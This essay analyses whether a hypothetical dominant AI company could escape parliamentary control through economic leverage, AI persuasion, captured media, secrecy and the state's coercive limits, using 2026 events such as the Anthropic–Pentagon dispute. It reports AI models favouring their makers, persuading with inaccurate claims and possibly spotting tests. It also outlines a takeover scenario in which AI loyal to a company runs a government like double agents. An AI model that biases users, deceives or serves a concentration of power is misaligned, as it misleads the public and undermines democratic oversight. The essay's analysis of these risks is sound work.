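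Oman shows that a state may look after its people without competitive elections. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make revolts less threatening, though that also depends on whether soldiers and officials could still refuse orders.

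People can also receive money without having control. As in Hadshar's scenario of elections won by promising handouts, Alder might be willing to fund a comfortable income for everyone as long as parliament left its merger and its compute alone. The example of pensioners is therefore a good reply to the prediction that most people will end up destitute, but a weaker one to the claim that they will lose the power to make decisions adverse to companies like Alder.

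### Would people react in time?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their account every feedback makes matters worse, but people have often organised against changes they disliked. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause a run that makes it fail, and the expectation of mass unemployment could likewise cause a political upheaval before many people had lost their jobs. Jedlička argues that such an upheaval would make a smooth decline less likely, but does not claim that it would end well.

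The American elections of 2026 give this objection some support, since voters were already worried about AI while most of them still had work, paid taxes and could strike. Davidson also argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that because the process is slow, people will understand it much better once it has started, and could use AI to help them respond.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit answers that people tend to assume some other part of society will solve the problem. Economists expect the state to tax AI companies, and political scientists expect voters or public opinion to hold the state accountable. Each expectation is reasonable on its own, but the state, the economy and culture would all rely less on people at the same time. This is a good reason not to trust any single safeguard too much, but it does not show that all of them would fail together.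 For example, a parliament could tax AI companies while most people still work, and later governments would find that revenue hard to give up.

Other readers think Drago and Laine worry about the wrong thing. One argued that economic incentives act slowly, and that if people do lose control to other people, an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying is a much more likely cause. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying get easier once people have lost their economic role. A government that needs its workers has to worry about how they will respond to a bill written by Alder's lobbyists, so Alder has fewer people to win over once the government no longer needs them.

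## Could control of AI and the media stop opposition from forming?

Voters who no longer work or pay much tax could still elect a parliament that would block Alder's merger, but they would want to do so only if they heard about the merger and thought it harmful. If Alder could influence what people know and want, it might never face a decision against it, and the four-stage test would show nothing wrong. Alder could try to persuade voters directly, buy the outlets and feeds they use, supply the AI assistants that voters and officials consult, or keep its abilities and dealings secret.

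### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. On average, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of methods moved them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial change.

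Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

A dominant company would not necessarily be the only one with this power. After extra training in persuasion, a small, publicly downloadable model was at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so Alder's critics could use a persuasive model too.

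Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from how much it writes. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

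Five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Alder would therefore have to keep repeating its case or make it shortly before a vote.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Alder could take advantage of this by finding the minority who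 like the merger and getting them to write to parliament. The committee chair might then mistake their letters for public opinion.

### Why the effect may shrink in a real campaign

A related study in *Nature* tested chatbots that argued for candidates in three national elections. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, switched to the chatbot's candidate (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025). But participants had agreed to take part and knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025).

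A real campaign must get voters' attention before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found, in surveys of about 10,400 Americans, that chatbots changed opinions roughly as well as videos and campaign adverts did. The researchers then advertised on Meta's platforms, offering $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message.

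Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded by chatbot, and $100 for each it persuaded by video advert. They reach these figures by assuming that chatbots work as well in real life as in the survey, while adverts keep only 1 per cent of their effect. The median expert they consulted expected adverts to keep 14 per cent, which would reduce the cost of adverts to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than for a chatbot.

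Campaigns in the 2026 midterms ran into the same difficulty. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used a chatbot to text voters even though he dislikes AI and wants to block data centres that lack local support. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, which led to about 400 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If one in 25 of those people changed sides, as in the American part of the *Nature* study, he would gain 16 votes. Suppliers of these chatbots are more hopeful. Convos, for example, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026).

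Participants in these experiments heard from only one persuader, whereas voters in an election also hear from the other side. Many voters also dislike being approached by a machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. People found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable than outreach by a human, and thought worse of the organisation behind it.

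A campaign can avoid that reaction by not mentioning the AI, and most American states allow this in text messages. Disclosure might make little difference to persuasion anyway. Chen and colleagues' chatbot changed opinions as much when it identified itself as an AI as when it posed as a human.

### Owning the outlets and the feeds

A media owner who enters politics already has an audience. Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, reached some parts of Italy earlier than others in the early 1980s. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares people who got the network early with people who got it later. When Berlusconi first stood for election in 1994, his party did better among those with early access, and this advantage lasted for five elections.

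An earlier version of *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* defines early access as access to Mediaset before 1985. In that period Mediaset showed only light entertainment, so early viewers did not learn their politics from its programmes. The effect came mainly from the very young and the old, who watched the most. Durante and colleagues also found that people who had watched as children were less civic-minded and less cognitively sophisticated as adults, and they think this made those viewers more receptive to Berlusconi's populism.

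This is good evidence that owning a popular medium can help its owner politically even without political broadcasts. But Berlusconi still lost the elections of 1996 and 2006 while his family controlled the network. He also used his advantage to win office himself, whereas Alder would be trying to control a government from outside.

Several owners of technology companies now control large media businesses. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns *The Washington Post* and announced in 2025 that its opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets. The family of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the cloud company Oracle, controls Paramount, which owns CBS News. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models.

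Elon Musk combines control of media and AI most closely. He owns the social network X and its built-in AI assistant, Grok, which Myers and Rosenbluth list among the chatbots explicitly meant to reflect their owners' views. Musk has said that Grok reads every post on X to decide what to recommend. In 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to exclude sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An engineering head at Musk's AI company, xAI, acknowledged that someone had added the instruction, and xAI removed it.

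These owners compete with one another and with many other outlets. In Peru, one small cable station was enough to end Montesinos's control of television news. Most of the candidates Musk backed in 2026 lost despite his control of X. An owner may have more influence on a subject that other outlets find too dull to cover, such as the terms of a cloud contract.

### Do AI assistants favour the companies that make them?

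A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, but hundreds of millions of people already use AI assistants every week, sometimes to discuss politics. In a country of 20 million voters, a campaign chatbot that got 1.7 per cent of them to talk, as Parsi's did, and changed one mind in ten would win over 34,000 people. If half of those voters asked Alder's assistant about politics and it changed only one mind in a hundred, it would win over 100,000. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that a message's influence depends on how many people it reaches as well as how well it persuades each of them.

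In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether assistants already favour their makers. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked questions such as whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it. Finke and Casper adjusted for how damaging each story was and how positive each model was about companies in general.

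The table shows how much more favourable each company's models were towards their own maker than towards other companies. A score of 1 would mean they always defended their maker and always condemned the others, and 0 would mean no favouritism.

| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
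| Google | −0.011 |

The evidence of favouritism is strong for the first four companies, while the scores for the last three are too close to zero to show any. In one of the most favourable answers, Anthropic's Claude advised a user to keep their subscription after reading about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. In another, DeepSeek's newest model said that an accusation by OpenAI was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more. Both answers are defensible, so a user who saw only one would have little reason to suspect bias.

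The study cannot establish why the bias exists. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or might produce the bias by accident, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be even-handed on political topics but also to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation. At all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model was the least biased. That could be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

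Other evidence is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely today's type of AI was to lead to human-level AI by 2035, and changed the company named in a post within the question. Two OpenAI models gave the same estimate whether or not the post named OpenAI, and Google's Gemini gave a slightly lower one when it named Google.

Finke and Casper's method would also miss a bias that all the companies' models share, because it measures how much better a model treats its own maker than the other AI companies. If every model favored all AI companies equally, every score in the table would be zero. A voter who distrusted what Alder's assistant said about the merger could ask Birch's assistant, but that would not help much with a question about taxing both companies.

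Experiments have shown that AI assistants' writing suggestions can also change what people write and what they believe afterwards. Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, later interviewed 19 people who had written with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Bhat found that writers spent much of their effort judging the AI's suggestions instead of developing their own ideas. They did not notice the AI's influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

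In practice, people may edit AI drafts very little. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals. An AI model turned each view into a paragraph, which the participant could edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, usually slightly. If people wrote to parliament this way, Alder's assistant could soften thousands of letters about the merger without changing the writers' opinions.

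Nobody knows whether small daily influences on people's opinions add up over years. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that a single short article or video can affect opinions for up to a week. But they calculated that detecting the cumulative effect of repeated exposure would require an unrealistically large number of participants.

### When officials ask AI for advice

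Alder would need to influence far fewer officials than voters. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests that AI models can help policymakers gather and interpret evidence, and are perhaps best at drafting. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models as advisers on real Romanian bills. Neither paper measures how often officials rely on such help, but some officials clearly use it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked AI tools for a second opinion.

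Using AI does not by itself give the AI's maker control. The Brazilian councillor chose the subject, and the council could have voted no. The danger is greater when the adviser has an interest in the decision, as in the 80,000 Hours scenario, where a government council's AI systems secretly favour the company that wants to merge.

Suppose an aide asks Alder's assistant to list the ways parliament could respond to the merger. If the list leaves out a ban, the aide will probably notice, because a ban is a well-known option. But if the assistant drafts a definition of "merger" that does not cover long-term contracts to share data centres, she may well miss the gap. Parliament could then pass its ban, and Alder and Birch could still combine through such contracts. Lawyers and rival companies might spot the problem, provided they don't rely on the same assistant.

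### What companies can keep secret

Parliament also can't object to what it doesn't know about. If Alder and Birch agreed privately to share their models, the committee chair would have no merger to investigate. In the United States, data-centre developers have asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a site, so residents may learn of a project only after their representatives have spent months negotiating it.

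An AI company can also change a product without the public knowing what has changed. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which had the same name, and that its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Measuring the difference took an experiment with thousands of participants, and outsiders cannot run such a test on a model that a company uses only internally.

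Employees may know more, but a company can make it costly for them to talk. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

Selling shares to the public makes some secrets harder to keep. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the company's revenue, spending commitments and how its founders control it, but it did not have to reveal everything the company's best models can do. A company rich enough to do without outside investors could avoid publishing a prospectus.

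Secrecy can create opposition. In a March 2026 poll, 76 per cent of Americans thought companies were not open enough about their use of AI, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*.

### Americans turned against AI anyway

The same poll, by Quinnipiac University, found that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. It also found that 65 per cent opposed building AI data centres where they live, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*).

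Other polls used different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but they also show widespread hostility. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent the year before. Attitudes had been improving for two years before that rise. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that by October, 57 per cent called AI bad for society. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports another poll in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast.

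The best evidence that AI companies cannot yet stop opposition from forming is that people turned against AI while using it more. In the Quinnipiac poll, over half said they used AI for research, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Under-30s were more hostile to AI than older people, even though they generally know it better. If assistants were making their users like the industry, the effect was too weak to outweigh what people saw in the news, at work or on their electricity bills.

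The polls are weaker evidence about what a company could do if it tried. There is no sign that any large developer has used its assistant in a sustained campaign against regulation, and hostility might have grown faster without the companies' influence. The companies also compete, and some of their leaders were publicly warning about AI's dangers. A single dominant company could give its assistant a consistent message, but it would risk a scandal if an employee or researcher exposed the practice.

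General hostility also has to become a specific demand before parliament can act on it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want AI development slowed but very few want it stopped, because they also think the country must compete with China and expect medical advances. Alder could accept those views and still keep its merger off the agenda, for example by presenting the merger as the way to stay ahead of China.

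Alder might not need to win that argument if people think opposing it is pointless. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), large majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI partly to gain power, yet two thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately. Voters who think this way may not bother to ask parliament for a ban, even if most of them would support one.

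## Could a government use its coercive power to overrule a dominant AI company?

Suppose parliament bans the merger, and Alder and Birch go ahead anyway. A court can fine Alder, freeze its bank accounts or order its owners to sell it in pieces. Ministers can withdraw its permits, tax inspectors can re-examine its past tax returns, and police can arrest its directors. Alder's lawyers can contest these measures, but it has only security guards, not an army, to resist them by force.

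Its wealth also depends on the law. The founders own a trillion-dollar company only because courts and banks recognise them as its owners and the share register lists them. If parliament transferred the shares to the state, the data centres would stay where they are, and many of the staff would probably keep working for the new owner. A democracy would usually have to pay compensation, but it can tax and borrow to do so. If Alder moved abroad, another state could do all the same things to it.

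In an essay that Asia Times republished, the blogger Noah Smith argues that a state needs a monopoly on force to make laws. Americans, for example, may own guns but not a tank with a working cannon. Smith expects any state, democratic or not, to try to take control of the most advanced AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. If Smith is right, a company's money and usefulness give it influence only as long as the state chooses not to use force.

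### Three companies that lost to a state

Men from Standard Oil forced Montana's government to act in 1903, but Standard Oil itself lost to the federal government eight years later. Around 1880 it refined about 90 per cent of American oil. Congress passed a law against monopolies in 1890, and when Ohio's supreme court ruled against the company two years later, its owners reorganized it under New Jersey's friendlier laws. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to split into 34 parts, which it did. Its shareholders received shares in every part, and its founder, John D. Rockefeller, grew even richer as the share prices rose.

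Russia moved faster against Yukos, one of its largest oil companies. Yukos's head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the country's richest man and financed opposition parties, and the company lobbied parliament to keep oil taxes low. In October 2003 armed agents arrested Khodorkovsky on his plane in Siberia. The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos. Fourteen months after the arrest, the government auctioned off its main production subsidiary, which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

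In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ma also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Ten days after the speech, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant.

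All three companies were very useful to their countries, but the state could defeat them without losing much because the refineries, oil wells and payment software kept working under new owners or stricter rules. A list of famous defeats, however, leaves out the companies that states decided not to fight. The three cases also differ in who decided. In the United States, Congress wrote the law, the president's lawyers brought the case and independent judges ruled on it, which took 21 years in all. In Russia and China, the people at the top could act within months or days because no court or parliament was likely to stop them.

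### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government used its coercive power against AI companies several times, though none of them was dominant. The longest dispute was between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how it began in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

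Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do or switch off a model the department had installed. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

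On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both dangerous to the military and essential to it.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the health department told staff to identify what depended on it, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of War gave itself six months to stop using Claude.

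The order to contractors was much more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of government customers. The technology analyst Ben Thompson pointed out in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that Anthropic runs on computers belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have military contracts. He also noted that Hegseth's order seemed to go beyond what the law allowed.

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results on much the same facts. The table draws on the California order and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

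| | District court, California (27 August) | Appeals court, Washington (25 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage a system | "Any person" may manipulate it |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | None once a model is installed | It shapes each new version in training |
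| Result | Struck down the wider ban, including the order to contractors | Upheld the removal of Claude from the department's systems and contracts |

The California judge, Rita Lin, doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that Anthropic's motives did not matter, since even a well-meaning supplier could leave the military with a model that would not perform its tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

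In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but contractors can use it for everything else.

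The government has so far won the narrow dispute. Michael said on 20 November that the department no longer used Claude for war activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the department had used Claude in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, so even a military determined to drop a supplier could not do so immediately.

The government did not break the company either. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Its stock market listing in November was the largest ever. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. The order to contractors could have done far more damage, but Lin temporarily blocked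 the designation behind it within a month and struck down both the order and the designation in August.

The department could do without Claude because it had alternatives. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Hegseth's order, and by May eight technology companies had agreed to supply its classified systems. A government that tried the same thing with a dominant company might have no other supplier.

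### Export controls on two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, to the public and a related one, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the models. Such controls normally restrict what companies may send abroad, but these barred access by any foreign national, even one living in the United States. Harris and Cho recount that Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all its customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

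The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the controls to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the administration was mainly continuing its feud with Anthropic. Both explanations could be true. Models of this class are very good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the government gave "little to no justification", so outsiders have little basis for judging its reasons.

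This is the clearest example from 2026 of a state overruling an AI company. One department took a leading developer's best products off the market without a trial or a vote in Congress, and the developer obeyed. Alder could lobby against such an order or challenge it in court, but its directors could go to prison for deliberately breaking export controls.

### A voluntary review that companies can hardly refuse

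Ten days before the export controls, Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system in which the government would examine the most advanced models before their release. The industry had helped to soften the order. The White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The version Trump signed 12 days later gave the government less time to examine each model than the 90 days in the draft, according to Lawfare.

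The order did not require a licence. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required one without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress. Yet later in June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of customers that the White House had approved. OpenAI had not planned this limit until the White House asked for it, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. But OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

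OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Michael, who is also vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to Cato. Such a threat can work like structural power in reverse, because an AI company may delay a model based only on a guess about how the White House would react.

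Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly completed the detailed rules in early August but declined to publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-October Conner was still asking who had been allowed to read the rules and which models they covered.

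Some early review of powerful models may well be sensible, and companies could hardly be trusted to do all of it themselves. The danger is that a government can attach other conditions to its approval. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration can extract concessions from a company that needs its approval to earn revenue. Those concessions might start with safety and eventually extend to what a model may tell its users.

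### Thompson against Ball

Thompson thinks a conflict like Anthropic's was bound to happen. He starts from Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nuclear weapons limit even the United States, which can bomb Iran but hardly North Korea. If AI becomes as important, a company that controls it has a base of power that could rival the American military. Thompson concludes that no government will tolerate this, and that unless the company leaves final decisions to Congress and the president, the government will destroy it or remove its leader. He accepts that today's models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival the military, but notes that Amodei expects them to become extremely powerful.

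Thompson also raises a democratic objection to Anthropic's position, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but can't remove Amodei. Thompson would rather have Congress pass new surveillance laws than have an unelected executive set the limits.

Dean Ball, who was the main staff author of Trump's AI Action Plan according to the Hoover Institution, strongly opposed what the administration did to Anthropic. His essay "Clawed", which Asia Times quotes at length, concedes to Thompson that private companies probably shouldn't set policy for the military and that the military probably shouldn't accept such terms. But the department could have cancelled the contract and explained why. Instead, Ball writes, it told every company in America to "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He argues that if a government can do this to a company over a contract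 dispute, it can do it to anyone, so private property offers little protection. He sees the episode as part of the American republic's long decline into arbitrary rule.

Thompson and Ball are often answering different questions. Thompson is predicting what states will do to a company that could rival them, while Ball is judging what a constitutional government may do to a supplier it dislikes. They do disagree about whether cancelling the contract would have been enough. In 2026 it would have been, because the department had other suppliers and Anthropic could not interfere with models it had already delivered. Ball's argument is therefore stronger about what happened. But if Alder had AI that could rival the army, it would still have that AI after its contract was cancelled, and Thompson's argument would be much harder to answer.

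Even so, a government that refuses to tolerate a rival may lose to it. Smith writes that if a few companies controlled obedient superhuman AI, the US government would be "simply another legacy organization". Smith's argument therefore depends on the state acting before a company controls such AI.

### When would the state's advantage fail?

Acting early is difficult for a government that has to win in court. The federal case against Standard Oil took four and a half years from the lawsuit to the final ruling. If a company's capital doubled every year, as Davidson estimated, it would grow about 23-fold in that time (2⁴·⁵ ≈ 23). Alder could therefore be much more powerful by the time judges ordered it to split up than when the government sued. The export controls of June 2026 show that the executive can act much faster, but nobody had to justify them in public first.

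The state would also struggle to overrule a company it could not do without. Russia could seize oil wells and keep pumping. A government that seized Alder would get its data centres and a copy of its current models, but it might not get the next model if the engineers left. The appeals court in Washington observed that the military cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". A government that depends on one company for its operations therefore has a reason to keep that company's staff happy.

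The blog Planned Obsolescence describes an extreme version of this dependence. As AI gets better at hacking, fraud and controlling drones, the police and the army will need AI to defend against these threats. If AI also speeds up its own development, a company a few months ahead could soon have AI that no rival can match. The government would then have to trust that company's AI to protect it from that same AI. If the AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. The company might also keep its best systems to itself and use them to design weapons. All this assumes very rapid progress and a lasting lead. Planned Obsolescence notes that the top companies have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years.

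A government can also have enough power to overrule a company but be divided over whether to use it. In 2026 the Department of War called Anthropic "hostile", while senior White House officials held friendly talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos. Such disagreement can be healthy because it gives someone a chance to correct a mistake. But it also gives a company allies inside the government, and the calls that softened the June order suggest that the industry had such allies.

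Alder might buy off the officials who make the decision. This would be easier if there were only a few of them and they didn't publish their reasons. Blocking an act of parliament may take dozens of votes, but a licence might need only one signature. A secret power to ban models is strong against AI companies, but it is also valuable for them to capture, because an official who can ban a model without explanation can approve one the same way.

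### The people who can refuse orders

Every power a state has over Alder depends on people to carry out orders. A tax demand needs inspectors, a raid needs police officers, and a court order has little effect if nobody enforces it. These people usually obey because they think the orders are lawful, or because they expect their colleagues to obey. When enough of them refuse, the person giving the orders may have no power, as the oligarchs' leader found in Florence in 1434.

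Refusal can also protect a parliament from its own government. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back. Within hours, 190 members had entered the building and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied before morning. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

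AI could remove this protection by taking over the work of the people who might refuse. If Alder controlled the systems that did the work of police and tax inspectors, the government might be unable to enforce a decision against Alder. If the president controlled those systems, he or she could easily coerce the company, but also everyone else. In either case, parliament would lose the soldiers and officials who could have taken its side.

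Both uses that Anthropic refused to allow, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, would reduce the government's need for such people. Watching a whole population once took a large staff, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. Anthropic argued publicly that fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day. The government responds that elected leaders should decide when a weapon is ready, and that a rival country may build such weapons anyway. Developers could also try to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, but somebody would still have to decide which orders it should treat as unlawful.

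Disobedience can also harm democracy. Soldiers weaken it when they refuse a lawful order to protect a parliament, and officials can quietly obstruct a reform that voters chose. Needing many people's cooperation makes it harder for one person in a government or company to take control, but it doesn't guarantee a just outcome.

### Which part of the state would win?

When Hegseth attacked Anthropic, he said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". But Gruber (2026), replying to Thompson, observed that Congress, the people's elected legislature, was absent from the whole dispute, and that only Congress could legally rename the Department of Defense. By October the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The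 president and his officials used older laws, or no law, to introduce the ban on Anthropic, the export controls and the review system.

These events are good evidence that the executive can overrule an AI company of today's size, but very weak evidence that a legislature can. In Russia, Khodorkovsky had won influence in parliament, and the president brought him down anyway. Parliament gained no power from his fall, and its opposition parties lost one of their richest backers. When decision-making power passes from a company to a president, the gap between parliament's formal and real power can remain just as wide.

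The courts did better in 2026. In March, Judge Lin ordered agencies to suspend the government-wide ban on Claude, and the agency that manages federal purchasing put Anthropic back on its lists. The executive branch had publicly declared its decision final, but it complied. Her ruling weakened the government against one company but kept its power within the law. A dominant company could use the same legal protections to delay a justified break-up for years, as Standard Oil did. But if a society removed those protections to strengthen the state, it would have to trust whoever held power next.

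The greatest danger to parliament may come when the executive and the company have no reason to fight. Parliament can pass a ban, but the executive has to enforce it. Suppose the president wants Alder's help watching political opponents, and Alder wants its merger to go through. The president tells the competition authority to drop the case, and Alder supplies the surveillance systems. The ban is still law, but nobody enforces it. Neither partner has to control the other. If Birch objected, the president might even break it up. That would make the state look strong even though parliament had lost control of both the president and Alder.

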